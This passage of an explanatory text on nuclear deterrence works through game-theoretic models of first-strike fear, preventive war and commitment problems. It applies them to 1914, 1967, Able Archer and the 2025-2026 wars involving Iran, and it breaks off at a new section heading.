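A state with a secure arsenal should hold back even if it is 90% sure that its rival is about to attack. Waiting brings it an average of −48.5 points, compared with −59 for striking first. Striking first would hardly reduce the damage, and it would give up the remaining 10% chance of peace.

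With vulnerable forces, both states still prefer peace, and each would lose 40 points by attacking a peaceful rival. But if the chance of being attacked is 50%, waiting brings 30 points and striking brings 40. Adding weapons lowers the payoff of striking a peaceful rival by 10 points, as deterrence theory would expect, but it lowers the payoff of being struck first by 40. More weapons therefore give a state more reason to attack out of fear, even though they reduce its incentive to attack for gain.

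Schelling derived the same limit for a simpler game in which peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being caught by surprise −0.5. The limit in this game is 50%. Suppose both sides know that each has a 20% chance of attacking through madness or error. Holding back is worth 0.7 on average and striking 0.4, so both hold back. Neither needs to worry about what the other fears, because each can work out that the other will also choose to hold back. If one side's chance is instead 60%, its rival chooses to strike, and that side, expecting this, strikes too.

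In Schelling's game, therefore, either the known danger is large enough to start a war by itself, or fear does not increase it at all. This reassuring result depends on both sides knowing the numbers and knowing that the other side knows them.

### Why small private doubts matter

In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, the benefit of peace varies a little from one period to the next, and neither state sees it exactly. Each has its own estimate, with a small error that the other can't see. In the most peaceful equilibrium, each state holds back when its estimate is above some cutoff and attacks when it is below. A state whose estimate is near the cutoff can't tell whether its rival's estimate is above or below it.

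In a simplified version with the vulnerable forces in the table, the states are unsure of the total value of peace, and their estimates are off by at most a few points.

1. A state that puts the value of peace below 60 attacks whatever it expects the rival to do, because attacking a peaceful rival is worth 60.
2. A state that puts it at 61 would hold back if it were sure of the rival. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and may be below 60. Being struck first would be so costly that this state attacks too.
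3. A state that puts it at 62 has to reckon with a rival that puts it at 61 and would now attack, so it also attacks. The same reasoning applies to 63, 64 and higher estimates.
4. The reasoning stops at 120. A state exactly at the cutoff thinks there is an even chance that its rival is below it. Waiting then brings half of 120 and half of −40, which is 40, and striking brings half of 60 and half of 20, which is also 40.

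The true value is 100, so both states estimate it at about 100 and attack. Each knows that peace is better for both and that its rival knows this too, but neither can be sure the other is confident enough to wait.

Strategic risk is uncertainty about what the other side will do, which arises because each side sees the situation slightly differently. At the cutoff, each side thinks the other is as likely to attack as not, so peace has to be the better choice at those odds. Two similar rivals therefore pass the fear test if V − F is greater than W − S, or equivalently if V is greater than F + W − S. That sum is 120 for the vulnerable forces and 140 for the better-armed ones, so peace, worth 100, fails the test in both cases. For the secure arsenals the sum is −45, so they pass.

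Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove the result for errors that shrink towards zero, so even tiny errors are enough. In that limit, a state almost never holds back while its rival attacks, yet how much it would lose by being caught that way still determines whether peace can last. If the rivals fail the test, immediate war is the only possible outcome once these errors are present. If they pass, lasting peace is possible but not certain, because states that expect each other to attack will still attack.

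The fear can start only if at least one government sees some chance, however small, that peace will look so bad to one side that it would attack a peaceful rival. The argument also assumes that the two governments cannot settle their doubts by talking. Real cabinets do not reason through sixty steps, but a frightened one may decide, without working through any of them, that it cannot wait if it thinks an attack is as likely as not.

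### When more weapons make peace less safe

If both sides know all the payoffs, more weapons on both sides always help keep the peace, because they make attacking more damaging for the attacker. Under strategic risk, they can undermine peace by making a surprise attack much worse for the side that suffers it.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel illustrate this with a model in which two states fight over a prize. Each state's chance of winning is its share of the weapons, and the damage it suffers depends on the other's weapons. A surprise attack makes the attacker's weapons more effective and the victim's less effective. Suppose the prize is worth 80 points, and striking first doubles the effect of the attacker's weapons and halves that of the victim's. Suppose also that damage rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off because little is left to destroy. Half a unit of weapons does 1 point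 of damage, 1 unit does 2, 2 units do 10, 4 do 80, 8 do 98 and 16 do 100.

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Highest chance of attack at which peace is better, if V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 63 | 38 | 6 | 54% |
| 2 units | 62 | 30 | −64 | 29% |
| 4 units | 54 | −40 | −82 | 52% |
| 8 units | −16 | −58 | −84 | 82% |

F falls all the way down the table, so the temptation test gets easier to pass with every addition, but the same is not true of the fear test. When each side has 2 units, a state that strikes first faces only half its rival's strength and suffers 2 points of damage, while its victim suffers 80, so peace fails. With 8 units, even half the victim's weapons do 80 points of damage to the attacker, so striking first no longer offers much protection.

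Chassang and Padro i Miquel use the result to reconcile the common beliefs that nuclear weapons helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Very destructive weapons make peace more stable, but moderately destructive ones can make it less stable.

That conclusion assumes that, with very large arsenals, the extra cost of being struck first becomes as small as it can be. This is true if both sides have a secure second strike, but not for a large force on a few known airfields, however powerful its bombs are. Wohlstetter's ten dispersed bombers would behave in this model like an intermediate weapon, even though they carry hydrogen bombs.

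### What this means for mutual assured destruction

If both sides have a secure second strike, fear alone gives neither much reason to attack. In the running example, V − F is 150 and W − S is 5, so the extra loss from being struck first, compared with fighting on equal terms, would have to be 30 times as large before the fear test failed. Coordination failure threatens MAD mainly where a first strike could weaken retaliation.

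The safety margin can shrink quickly because the same weakness affects both quantities in the test. If one side learns to find the other's submarines, or to destroy the command posts that would order a reply, it expects less retaliation. Its payoff from a first strike rises, so V − F falls. The vulnerable side now does worse if it is struck first, so W − S rises. Missile defences that could stop a weakened reply have a similar effect. In a paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that such weapons limit the possibility of retaliation.

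Fear of a first strike is more dangerous when both states are vulnerable than when only one is. For dissimilar rivals, peace passes the fear test if each state prefers peace to a surprise attack and the product of their V − F terms exceeds the product of their W − S terms. For the two vulnerable states, 40 × 40 is 1,600 and 60 × 60 is 3,600, so peace fails. If only B is vulnerable, A would lose 40 points by attacking a peaceful B and 5 by waiting too long, while B would lose 150 and 60. The products are then 6,000 and 300, so peace passes easily.

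Unequal strength can reduce both sides' fear, because the stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker one gains little by launching one. But inequality also makes the stronger state more tempted to attack, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel stress that the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. When the imbalance is great, an analyst should worry less about panic and more about whether the stronger state still expects an attack to leave it worse off.

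A state can also frighten its rival by trying to look resolute. Putting bombers on alert or moving missiles forward makes a threat of retaliation more believable, but the rival may see it as preparation for a first strike. Steps that help a state pass the credibility check can therefore make it harder to pass the fear check, especially if the forces on alert could destroy the rival's weapons.

### False alarms

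Schelling thought that a faulty warning system could make rational players behave like nervous ones. The system may miss an attack by mistaking aircraft for seagulls, or raise a false alarm by mistaking seagulls for attacking aircraft. Unless it spends more, a government that wants to miss fewer real attacks has to accept more false alarms, and a false alarm may lead it to attack a peaceful rival.

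Suppose one side comes to think an attack by the other is more likely and tells its officers to act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side sees this and lowers its own standard of evidence, which gives the first side a reason to lower its standard further. Here the danger grows gradually instead of appearing all at once, and it may level off or keep growing.

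Even if it levels off, both sides end up in more danger than necessary. In the symmetrical version of the model, in which both sides must have identical systems, they would do best to agree to have no warning system. Such an agreement is hard to enforce because the most important part of the system is a decision rule, and although inspectors can count radars, they can't see how long a commander will wait to be sure a warning is real. Schelling suggested measures that both sides could observe, such as forces with little capacity for surprise attack. The richer side might even pay to improve the other's warning system.

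This model assumes that waiting puts a state at a disadvantage. A government whose submarines can still retaliate next week does not need to act on a radar signal today. A secure second strike therefore makes false alarms less dangerous and an attack less tempting. A state gives up some of that safety if it plans to launch its missiles as soon as it detects a possible attack.

### How a few hawks can frighten everyone

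In Schelling's model, the fear begins with false alarms from machines, but it can also begin with doubts about what the other government wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied two states that must decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Cost includes politics and morals as well as money, so a leader whose voters want more missiles has a low cost. A few states have such low costs that they always build, and the rest would prefer that neither side did.

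Suppose a state loses 10 points if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 0.4 if it is the only one armed. Each state's cost of building weapons is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The 5% of states with costs below 0.4, the hawks, always build. Any other state then faces at least a 5% chance of meeting an armed rival, so building is worth at least 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88 to it. Every state with a cost below 0.88 therefore builds, which is 11% of states. If 11% build, building is worth more, so 18% build. The next rounds bring 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Both states end up building weapons, even though there is a 90% chance that neither is a hawk.

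The spread needs enough states at every cost level. If 5% of states were hawks and everyone else had a cost of at least 4, building would be worth only 0.88 to the others, less than it would cost them, so none would join in. Baliga and Sjöström's condition for a complete spread is that for every cost c, the share of states with a cost of c or less must be at least c divided by the loss from being unarmed. Here, 40% of states would need costs of 4 or less, and only 5% have them. The spread also fails to start if both sides know one state's preferences.

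In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, tiny errors are enough for fear to spread because both states are looking at the same uncertain situation. Here, each state's motives are independent of the other's, and fear spreads only if the states are very uncertain about them. A rival that Washington has studied for fifty years may be hard to misread, while a new government with unknown aims is much easier to fear.

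Talking can help, even though a state can say anything without penalty and every state wants its rival to disarm. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most peaceful states and the hawks both send a friendly message, the hawks insincerely. Moderately tough states send a hostile one. If both messages are friendly, the peaceful states don't build weapons. If both are hostile, neither side builds, because hawks never send hostile messages. If the messages differ, both build. The moderately tough states accept this because they care most about matching the other side, and sending a hostile message lets them predict what it will do.

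The messages work by separating out the states that are neither hawkish nor fully peaceful. A peaceful state that receives a friendly message therefore knows that the sender is either peaceful too or one of a few hawks, and it can accept the risk of not arming. If hawks are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström's examples include a case of misplaced trust. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Hitler that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, and Hitler never meant to keep it. They also warn that their result on talking does not apply to decisions to start a war if the advantage of striking first is large, because the states may then be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Diplomacy is therefore likely to calm two nuclear states that suspect each other's motives but have secure forces, and much less likely to calm two that could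 each disarm the other by striking first.

### Whether a costlier war is a less likely one

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that raising the cost of war makes war less likely only above a certain cost, whereas deterrence theory usually assumes that the worse a war would be, the less likely it is. In their model, two states share a disputed territory, and each can hold back or seize more. If both seize, they fight. If only one does, the other can accept the loss or fight.

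Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 point and a state forced to respond would win a war 40% of the time. If war costs it 0.1, it expects 0.3 from fighting, so it will give up land until what remains is worth 0.3. If war costs 0.3, it will give up land until what remains is worth 0.1. The higher cost of war makes seizing land more rewarding, so each state is more likely to try it, and the two are more likely to collide. Once the cost reaches 0.4, the responding state will give up everything. Raising the cost further makes war worse without increasing the amount of land a state can seize, so conflict becomes less likely.

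A nuclear war would cost far more than 40% of the value of almost any disputed territory, so nuclear rivals should be well past the turning point. Baliga and Sjöström connect the rise and fall with the stability-instability paradox. They also show that when the cost of war is high, the game resembles Chicken, where a state presses its demands because it is not afraid enough.

In this model, the high cost of war seems to leave little room for wars of fear between nuclear states, because a state that holds back never has to face a war unless it chooses to fight. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states instead feared a surprise attack that led to war automatically, a high cost of war and a large first-strike advantage could produce spirals of fear. The cost of nuclear war can thus calm a rival that fears a land grab, since it can wait and then decide whether to fight, but frighten one that fears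 losing its arsenal overnight and so cannot wait.

### What happened in 1914, 1967 and 1983

The clearest historical support for the theory comes from 1914, when the same governments held different beliefs about war on land and at sea. Jervis writes that both sides expected the army that moved first to disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable advantage. Each side also knew that the other expected this. The armies rushed towards each other, but the navies prepared to defend themselves because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal defences protected a fleet that stayed at home.

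The beliefs about land warfare were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. States act on the payoffs they expect, so judging a rival requires knowing how its generals expect a war to go. Jervis adds that war might have broken out anyway. Germany thought attacking was the best way to expand as well as to protect itself, so fear was not its only motive.

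The same difficulty affects the most famous case of preemptive war, a war that a state starts because an attack on it seems imminent. In May 1967, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June, Israel attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Aircraft parked on open airfields are extremely vulnerable, and the side that struck second would have lost far more than in an even fight. The payoffs looked more like those of the vulnerable states in the table than those of the secure ones.

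Scholars disagree about whether Israel attacked from fear, and an E-International Relations article sets out both views. Dan Reiter argues that preemption is by nature "motivated by fear, not by greed" and that a climate of fear was crucial to Israel's decision. Roland Popp argues that Israeli leaders saw the blockade as an opportunity to change the status quo. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) also questions the usual description of the war as preemptive.

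Israel's quick victory does not settle whether it attacked out of fear, because it does not show how badly Israel would have fared if it had waited. American intelligence expected Israel to win even if Egypt struck first, which weakens the case for fear. But Israeli leaders may have cared less about winning than about how many people would die first. Fear and greed probably both played a part. The model suggests they are hard to separate because vulnerable aircraft make attacking more rewarding for a greedy state and waiting more dangerous for a frightened one.

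Preemptive wars are also rare. According to the Carnegie Council, Reiter counted only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 war. This suggests that fear of a first strike seldom starts a war by itself. Most pairs of states may pass the fear test because a surprise attack would not disarm either of them. Governments may also hold back because they don't want to be blamed for starting a war, which would lower F in the model. Neither explanation is very reassuring for two states whose small nuclear forces could be destroyed within hours.

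The most disputed nuclear case is Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a Western first strike since 1981, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet fear may have been real and dangerous. Some historians who have since studied Soviet-bloc archives doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

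We can learn little about fear from this case if the sceptics are right. If the American review was right, the case fits the secure row of the table, in which a government that thinks an attack quite likely still does better to wait. The Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles in hardened silos and others on submarines, so it could have retaliated after almost any attack. But every theory of deterrence predicts that a state with a secure arsenal will stay at peace, so the peaceful outcome is weak evidence for this particular theory. The alert itself is more worrying, because it put more weapons in the hands of officers who had less time to decide, and a false warning during it would have been harder to dismiss than in an ordinary week.

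## Checking whether holding back would keep the rival safe

A state may believe that its rival would retaliate, see no sign of an imminent attack, and still strike because it expects the rival to destroy it sooner or later. A threat of punishment deters a state only if the state can avoid the punishment by holding back.

This is why Schelling thought that deterrence needs both a threat and assurance, a believable promise to leave a peaceful rival alone. The threatener needs to know what the adversary values and fears. The adversary needs to know what would lead to violence and what would prevent it, and may also need to know what the threatener is not demanding.

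### When a government expects the worst either way

Suppose one government in the running example becomes convinced that its rival will destroy it within a few years, whatever it does. Holding back then brings a few quiet years followed by destruction, which is only slightly better than being struck today (−65). The value of peace, V, therefore falls from 100 to about −60. Striking first is still worth −50, so attacking is better by 10 points. The government's arsenal, its goals and the retaliation it expects have not changed.

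A bigger threat would not help much, because a government that already expects to lose its cities and its leaders has little left to lose. Assuring the government that its rival will not attack can do more. If a is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will leave it alone, holding back is worth 100a − 60(1 − a). This is more than −50, the value of attacking a rival that can surely retaliate, whenever a is above 10/160, or about 6%.

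The government needs far more confidence in its rival if a first strike would work well. With the vulnerable forces from the previous section, striking first is worth 60. If waiting and then being attacked is worth −35, the government will hold back only if it sees at least a 70% chance that its rival will leave it alone. A state with weak retaliatory forces therefore depends most on being trusted.

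### Telling a rival to stop and telling it to change

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something. A state that deters sets up its threat and waits, leaving the adversary to decide whether and when to test it. Compellence requires the state to act first and usually to keep up the pressure until the adversary gives in. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise the adversary can keep putting off compliance. The demand can be less clear too, since "Go back" raises the question of how far, while "Stop where you are" does not.

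Assurance is harder to give with a compellent demand. A state that obeys a deterrent threat keeps what it has, and each year without an attack gives it more reason to trust that obeying keeps it safe. But obeying a compellent threat means giving something up, and the state may wonder what will be demanded next. Schelling mentions a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is hidden. The mate laughs because a dead man can't tell them. The prisoner also has reason to stay silent if he suspects that they will kill him once he has talked.

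Whether a government keeps its promises also affects how other states respond to it. After Rome failed to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal, it asked the Volciani, a Spanish people, for an alliance. Their elder advised the Romans to look for allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum. A government that attacks a rival after promising to spare it can likewise expect the next rival to distrust its promises.

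### The commitment problem

Even a sincere promise may not be enough, because of the commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting every day doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

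A large advantage in attacking first can leave no deal that both states prefer to fighting. In the example of the province worth 100 points, any division that gave A between 50 and 70 points was better for both states than fighting. Now suppose that A's chance of winning, which was 60%, is 72% if it attacks first and 48% if B does. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 62 points, and B only if A gets at most 58, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the advantage of attacking first, here 24 points, is larger than the two states' combined costs of fighting, here 20.

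Fearon doubts that states often face this extreme case. Even in 1914, European leaders did not argue that the advantage of attacking made war inevitable, and their countries had been at peace for years with the same armies. He thinks a large first-strike advantage more often leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept, which makes other disagreements harder to settle.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extended the idea to disputes over things that can't be divided. If A and B can't split the province, they could still draw lots for it, with a 60% chance for A. A would expect 60 points instead of 50, and B 40 instead of 30. Powell compares this to two companies that choose binding arbitration to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. But the state that loses the draw can refuse to hand over the province, and no court can force it to.

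Better intelligence does not solve this kind of problem. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to find out. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Britain went to war after becoming more certain about its opponent, the opposite of what we would expect if every crisis were a misunderstanding.

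### A preventive war, worked through

In a preventive war, a state attacks because its rival will be stronger later. In Fearon's model, two states share a stake worth 1 point a year. Each year counts 90% as much as the one before, so keeping the whole stake forever is worth 10 points. Every year the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake.

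Suppose the declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 30% chance next year, and would lose 1 point from the fighting itself.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points to it.
2. Fighting next year would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The rising state knows this and will leave it just enough to prevent a war, which is also worth 2.
3. The most that the rising state can offer this year is the whole stake, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.
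4. The declining state attacks, because 5 is more than 2.8.

Both sides would have preferred a deal to war. If the declining state kept 0.55 points a year forever, it would have 5.5 points and the rising state would have 4.5, more than the 3 the rising state can expect from war. But both know that next year the rising state could take back most of the declining state's share without a fight.

If the chance of winning falls only to 55%, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than war, so the declining state can accept it. Below a threshold a little above 54%, it would prefer war. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect a future attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

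A fall of only six percentage points is enough to cause war only because the rising state in this model takes everything it can. Powell asks instead how generous the rising state could credibly be. Next year it could win 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 points by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. It can therefore promise the declining state at most 4, which makes peace worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to that state, less than the 5 it would get by fighting now. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 40%, peace would be worth up to 5.5, and a generous rival could prevent the war. With these numbers, no credible offer can prevent it once the chance falls below about 34%.

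Powell's general condition is that war follows if

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − (M1(t) + M2(t)).

M1 and M2 are what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting, B is the value of everything in dispute, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. The left side measures how far power shifts in one year, and the right side measures what fighting would waste. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 and the right side is 10 − (3 + 5) = 2. Powell finds the same pattern of large, fast shifts in preventive war, first-strike advantages, and disputes over land that gives military power.

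### Why nuclear weapons usually remove the motive, and how they can create it

The table uses Fearon's version again, in which the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 30%, but changes the cost of war. It assumes the rising state can at worst take the whole stake, leaving the declining state with nothing.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of war now | Highest value of peace | Better choice |
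|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | war |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | war |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | peace |
| 20 | −14 | 1 | peace |

The motive for preventive war disappears once war costs more than 5 points, half the value of the stake. At a cost of 20, the declining state would do better to concede everything today than to fight. A rational state that expects full nuclear retaliation therefore has no reason to start a preventive war, however fast its rival is growing.

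One exception is a state that considers domination worse than war. Suppose that the rising state could occupy the other or persecute its people, so that losing is worse than zero. It could then push the declining state until submission was barely better than fighting at 30% odds, which is worth 0.3 × 10 − 20 = −17. Peace today would be worth at most 1 − 0.9 × 17 = −14.3, and war today −14. The declining state would again have a motive to attack, but the margin is only 0.3, so a small mistake in any of the estimates would reverse the result.

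The other exception is a strike on a rival that can't yet retaliate. A rival that is building its first nuclear weapon may be no stronger on the battlefield next year, but its neighbour's losses from fighting it may jump from 1 point to 20. In Fearon's model, the neighbour would then give in to any demand, so peace is worth at most 1 to it and war now is worth 5. The model probably exaggerates the danger, since a neighbour with its own nuclear weapons could resist demands too. If the two later split the stake evenly, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and attacking would be a mistake. The case for a preventive strike therefore depends heavily on what the attacker thinks a nuclear rival could extort from it.

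The rising state can try to make itself less threatening. Fearon points out that it may gain by giving up some of its new strength, and he interprets the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example. Such a concession was not possible in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint there would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think the preventive motive caused the war alone, since German leaders at first hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

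### Concessions that weaken the state that makes them

In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to demand more. Both sides had wanted to avoid the costly war that followed.

Fearon later showed that such fears do not always lead to war. If each small concession shifts power only a little, the weaker state keeps conceding and never has enough reason to fight. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that the jump must be large if war is destructive. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, the concession has to change the probability of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

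Giving up a weapons programme can be a concession of this kind. A state that dismantles it all at once may lose its main protection against the government that demanded it. Dismantling it in stages lets the state stop if the other side breaks its word.

### Governments that fear for themselves and governments that tire of deterring

The models so far treat a state as one person, but a settlement may be good for a country and disastrous for its leaders. Powell models a government that shares its country's resources with an opposition. Suppose the government gets 80% of them in office and 20% out of office. It has a 30% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victorious war. The country has a 60% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the stake. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.36, to the government. A settlement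 that gives the country a share x is worth 0.38x. The government will therefore settle only if the country gets at least about 93% of the stake, but the other state will never offer more than 68%.

An assurance to the country is therefore not enough if the people who decide expect to lose office, or their lives, by accepting it.

Powell adds that a state may attack a rival it could deter, because deterrence itself is expensive. Suppose a state enjoys 1 point a year, worth 10 points in total, but has to spend 0.4 a year on forces that keep a rival in check. Deterring the rival for ever leaves it 6 points. If an attack costs 1 point and has an 80% chance of removing the rival for good, it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some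 form of dictatorship. He wondered whether "our duty to future generations" might then require starting the war at the best moment. The United States never did, but the letter shows that a sober government can consider attacking a rival it expects to deter.

### The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's wars with the United States and Israel show how a state treats two much stronger enemies when it stops believing that restraint will protect it. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. Iran has none, so these wars do not test deterrence between nuclear states.

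Iran had long stayed close to being able to build a bomb without building one. In theory this could deter an attack, because Iran might respond by quickly building a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a 2026 study, finds that the programme invited an attack instead. It describes how Iran at first used the programme as leverage, but from 2024, as its security worsened, had to treat it as a weak point to protect. The cheap-strike example suggests why the programme invited an attack, since an unfinished bomb makes a later war look much more damaging without making a war today any more damaging.

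In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and Israel killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. Rajan (2026) argues that the narrow targets made the aim clear and helped contain the war. Iran's limited retaliation damaged some American bases, and President Trump declared victory.

The second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of his senior commanders. O'Neill, in *The War in Iran*, writes that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the war as a chance for political collapse in Iran as well as retaliation or coercion. On that account, the attackers were trying to remove a threat instead of paying to contain it, which is close to what Eisenhower had considered. CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States' Iran Problem* explains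 that killing Khamenei was attractive because he controlled Iran's nuclear programme, its allied militias and its intelligence services, and had obstructed moderates for decades.

Yeganeh (2026) points out in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* that the regime survived. The White House had expected the war to last a few weeks, but in October it was still looking for a way to end it. A preventive attack that looks worthwhile if the attacker loses 1 point by fighting can easily be a mistake if it loses 5, and the attacker has to choose before it knows how much it will lose.

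Iran also responded very differently than in 2025. In March 2026, after an attack on South Pars, the world's largest gas field, the Revolutionary Guards struck energy facilities in Qatar. According to *当战略耐心崩溃* ("When strategic patience collapses"), by the Chinese commentator 江宁知府 (2026), no similar attack on South Pars followed. Iran's strikes may have deterred one, although the attackers could have had other reasons to leave the field alone.

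The same commentary attributes the change to years in which restraint gained Iran little. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran kept to its terms for another year, a policy President Rouhani called "strategic patience". From May 2019 it broke the agreement's limits in reversible steps, hoping to undo them in exchange for a restored agreement. After the killing of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran in 2024 and the American strikes of 2025, Iranian leaders concluded that their mild responses had encouraged their enemies.

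The two wars support the assurance argument, because Iran's response changed when the attackers' aims did, while the country and its ideology stayed the same. But two cases cannot prove the argument, and other differences between the wars could also explain the change. The second attack was larger, it killed the man who had kept Iran cautious, and it showed Iranian leaders that their limited retaliation in the first war had not prevented another.

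### Whether leaders who think they are doomed can be deterred

Cole Bucy, a former CIA analyst of Iran, argues in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (2026) that the strikes have probably persuaded Iran's surviving leaders that they are "dead men walking", whom threats can't deter. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was wounded in the airstrike that killed his father and his wife. Others around him had similar losses, and power moved towards military hardliners. Bucy thinks they see little to gain from caution and believe they can survive only by doing so much harm that the United States and its partners can no longer easily threaten the regime, even if this endangers the regime itself.

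Bucy admits that working out what Iranian leaders think is often "more art than science", since they rarely reveal their deliberations and may bluff in public. His account also describes two kinds of leader, which call for different policies. Most of it concerns leaders who take risks because they hope to survive. They still have something to lose, so a believable promise of safety might change their choice. Leaders who are sure they will die whatever they do have no reason to respond to a threat or a promise.

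Iran's behaviour also fits this reading better. 江宁知府 reports that reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran blocked, has become one of Iran's main bargaining chips. A government that expects to be destroyed whatever it does has little reason to bargain.

Other analysts disagree about how desperate Iran is. In *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (July 2026), Shuker and Milburn argued that Iran had a theory of victory and was dictating the terms of peace. If they are right, its leaders are aggressive because aggression has been working. In *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026), the Atlantic Council traces the leaders' toughness to the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. It expects them to fight before giving in but thinks time is against them. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, warns against treating the regime's survival as proof that it has become stronger. Some commentators think Iran's ideology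 made it impossible to deter long before the war, a claim that needs a separate test.

These readings imply different responses. If Iran is desperate, more pressure makes it more dangerous. If it is confident, a guarantee of safety might look like a reward for blocking the strait. If it is tough but weakening, its enemies may gain by waiting. The evidence suggests that Iran is acting from both fear and calculation, because it has taken great risks while continuing to bargain.

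### Iran's nuclear debate and the choice facing Washington

The wars have also changed the argument inside Iran about building a bomb. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, was defence minister in the 1990s. In October 2025 he said on television that if he could return to that time, he would support developing a bomb, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* by the Israeli research institute INSS.

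According to 江宁知府, the leadership was still divided in October 2026. One group wanted nuclear weapons as well as control of the Strait of Hormuz. The other argued that a bomb would cost a great deal and would not prevent conventional attacks, citing the strikes on nuclear-armed Russia. The second group is right that a nuclear-armed state can still suffer smaller attacks. But Ukraine's strikes on Russia have been far more limited than the campaign that killed Khamenei, and the first group hopes a bomb would prevent a campaign like that.

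Iran is at risk whether it builds a bomb or gives up its programme. While it is building one, its enemies have the strongest reason to attack, because attacking is still less dangerous than it would be later. If it gives up the programme, it has to trust governments that have attacked it twice. The United States and Israel worry that Iran will accept limits now and break them once it has recovered. Both sides might prefer a settlement to more war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. A June 2026 podcast title, listed under War on the Rocks' *The Iran Reckoning with Afshon Ostovar*, said that Iran and the United States had "sort of" reached an understanding, but it did not settle the conflict.

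American nuclear weapons have not resolved it either. Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* (2026) notes that they did not compel Iran to give in during either war. This is unsurprising, because few governments would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over such demands.

In late November 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a return to negotiations against another large bombing campaign. According to an NBC report cited in *Targeting Iran's leaders will create a more dangerous regime* (DePetris, 2026), American military officials had also proposed killing senior Iranian leaders to remove the hardliners and push the rest into accepting American terms. The threat could work only if Iranian leaders believed that those who accepted the terms would be left alive and in office. The proposal's supporters would therefore need to explain how they could protect a leader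 who accepted, and why that leader should expect the protection to last beyond the next change of policy in Washington or Jerusalem.

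## Checking whether the rival values something above survival

### Conflicting goals and goals above survival

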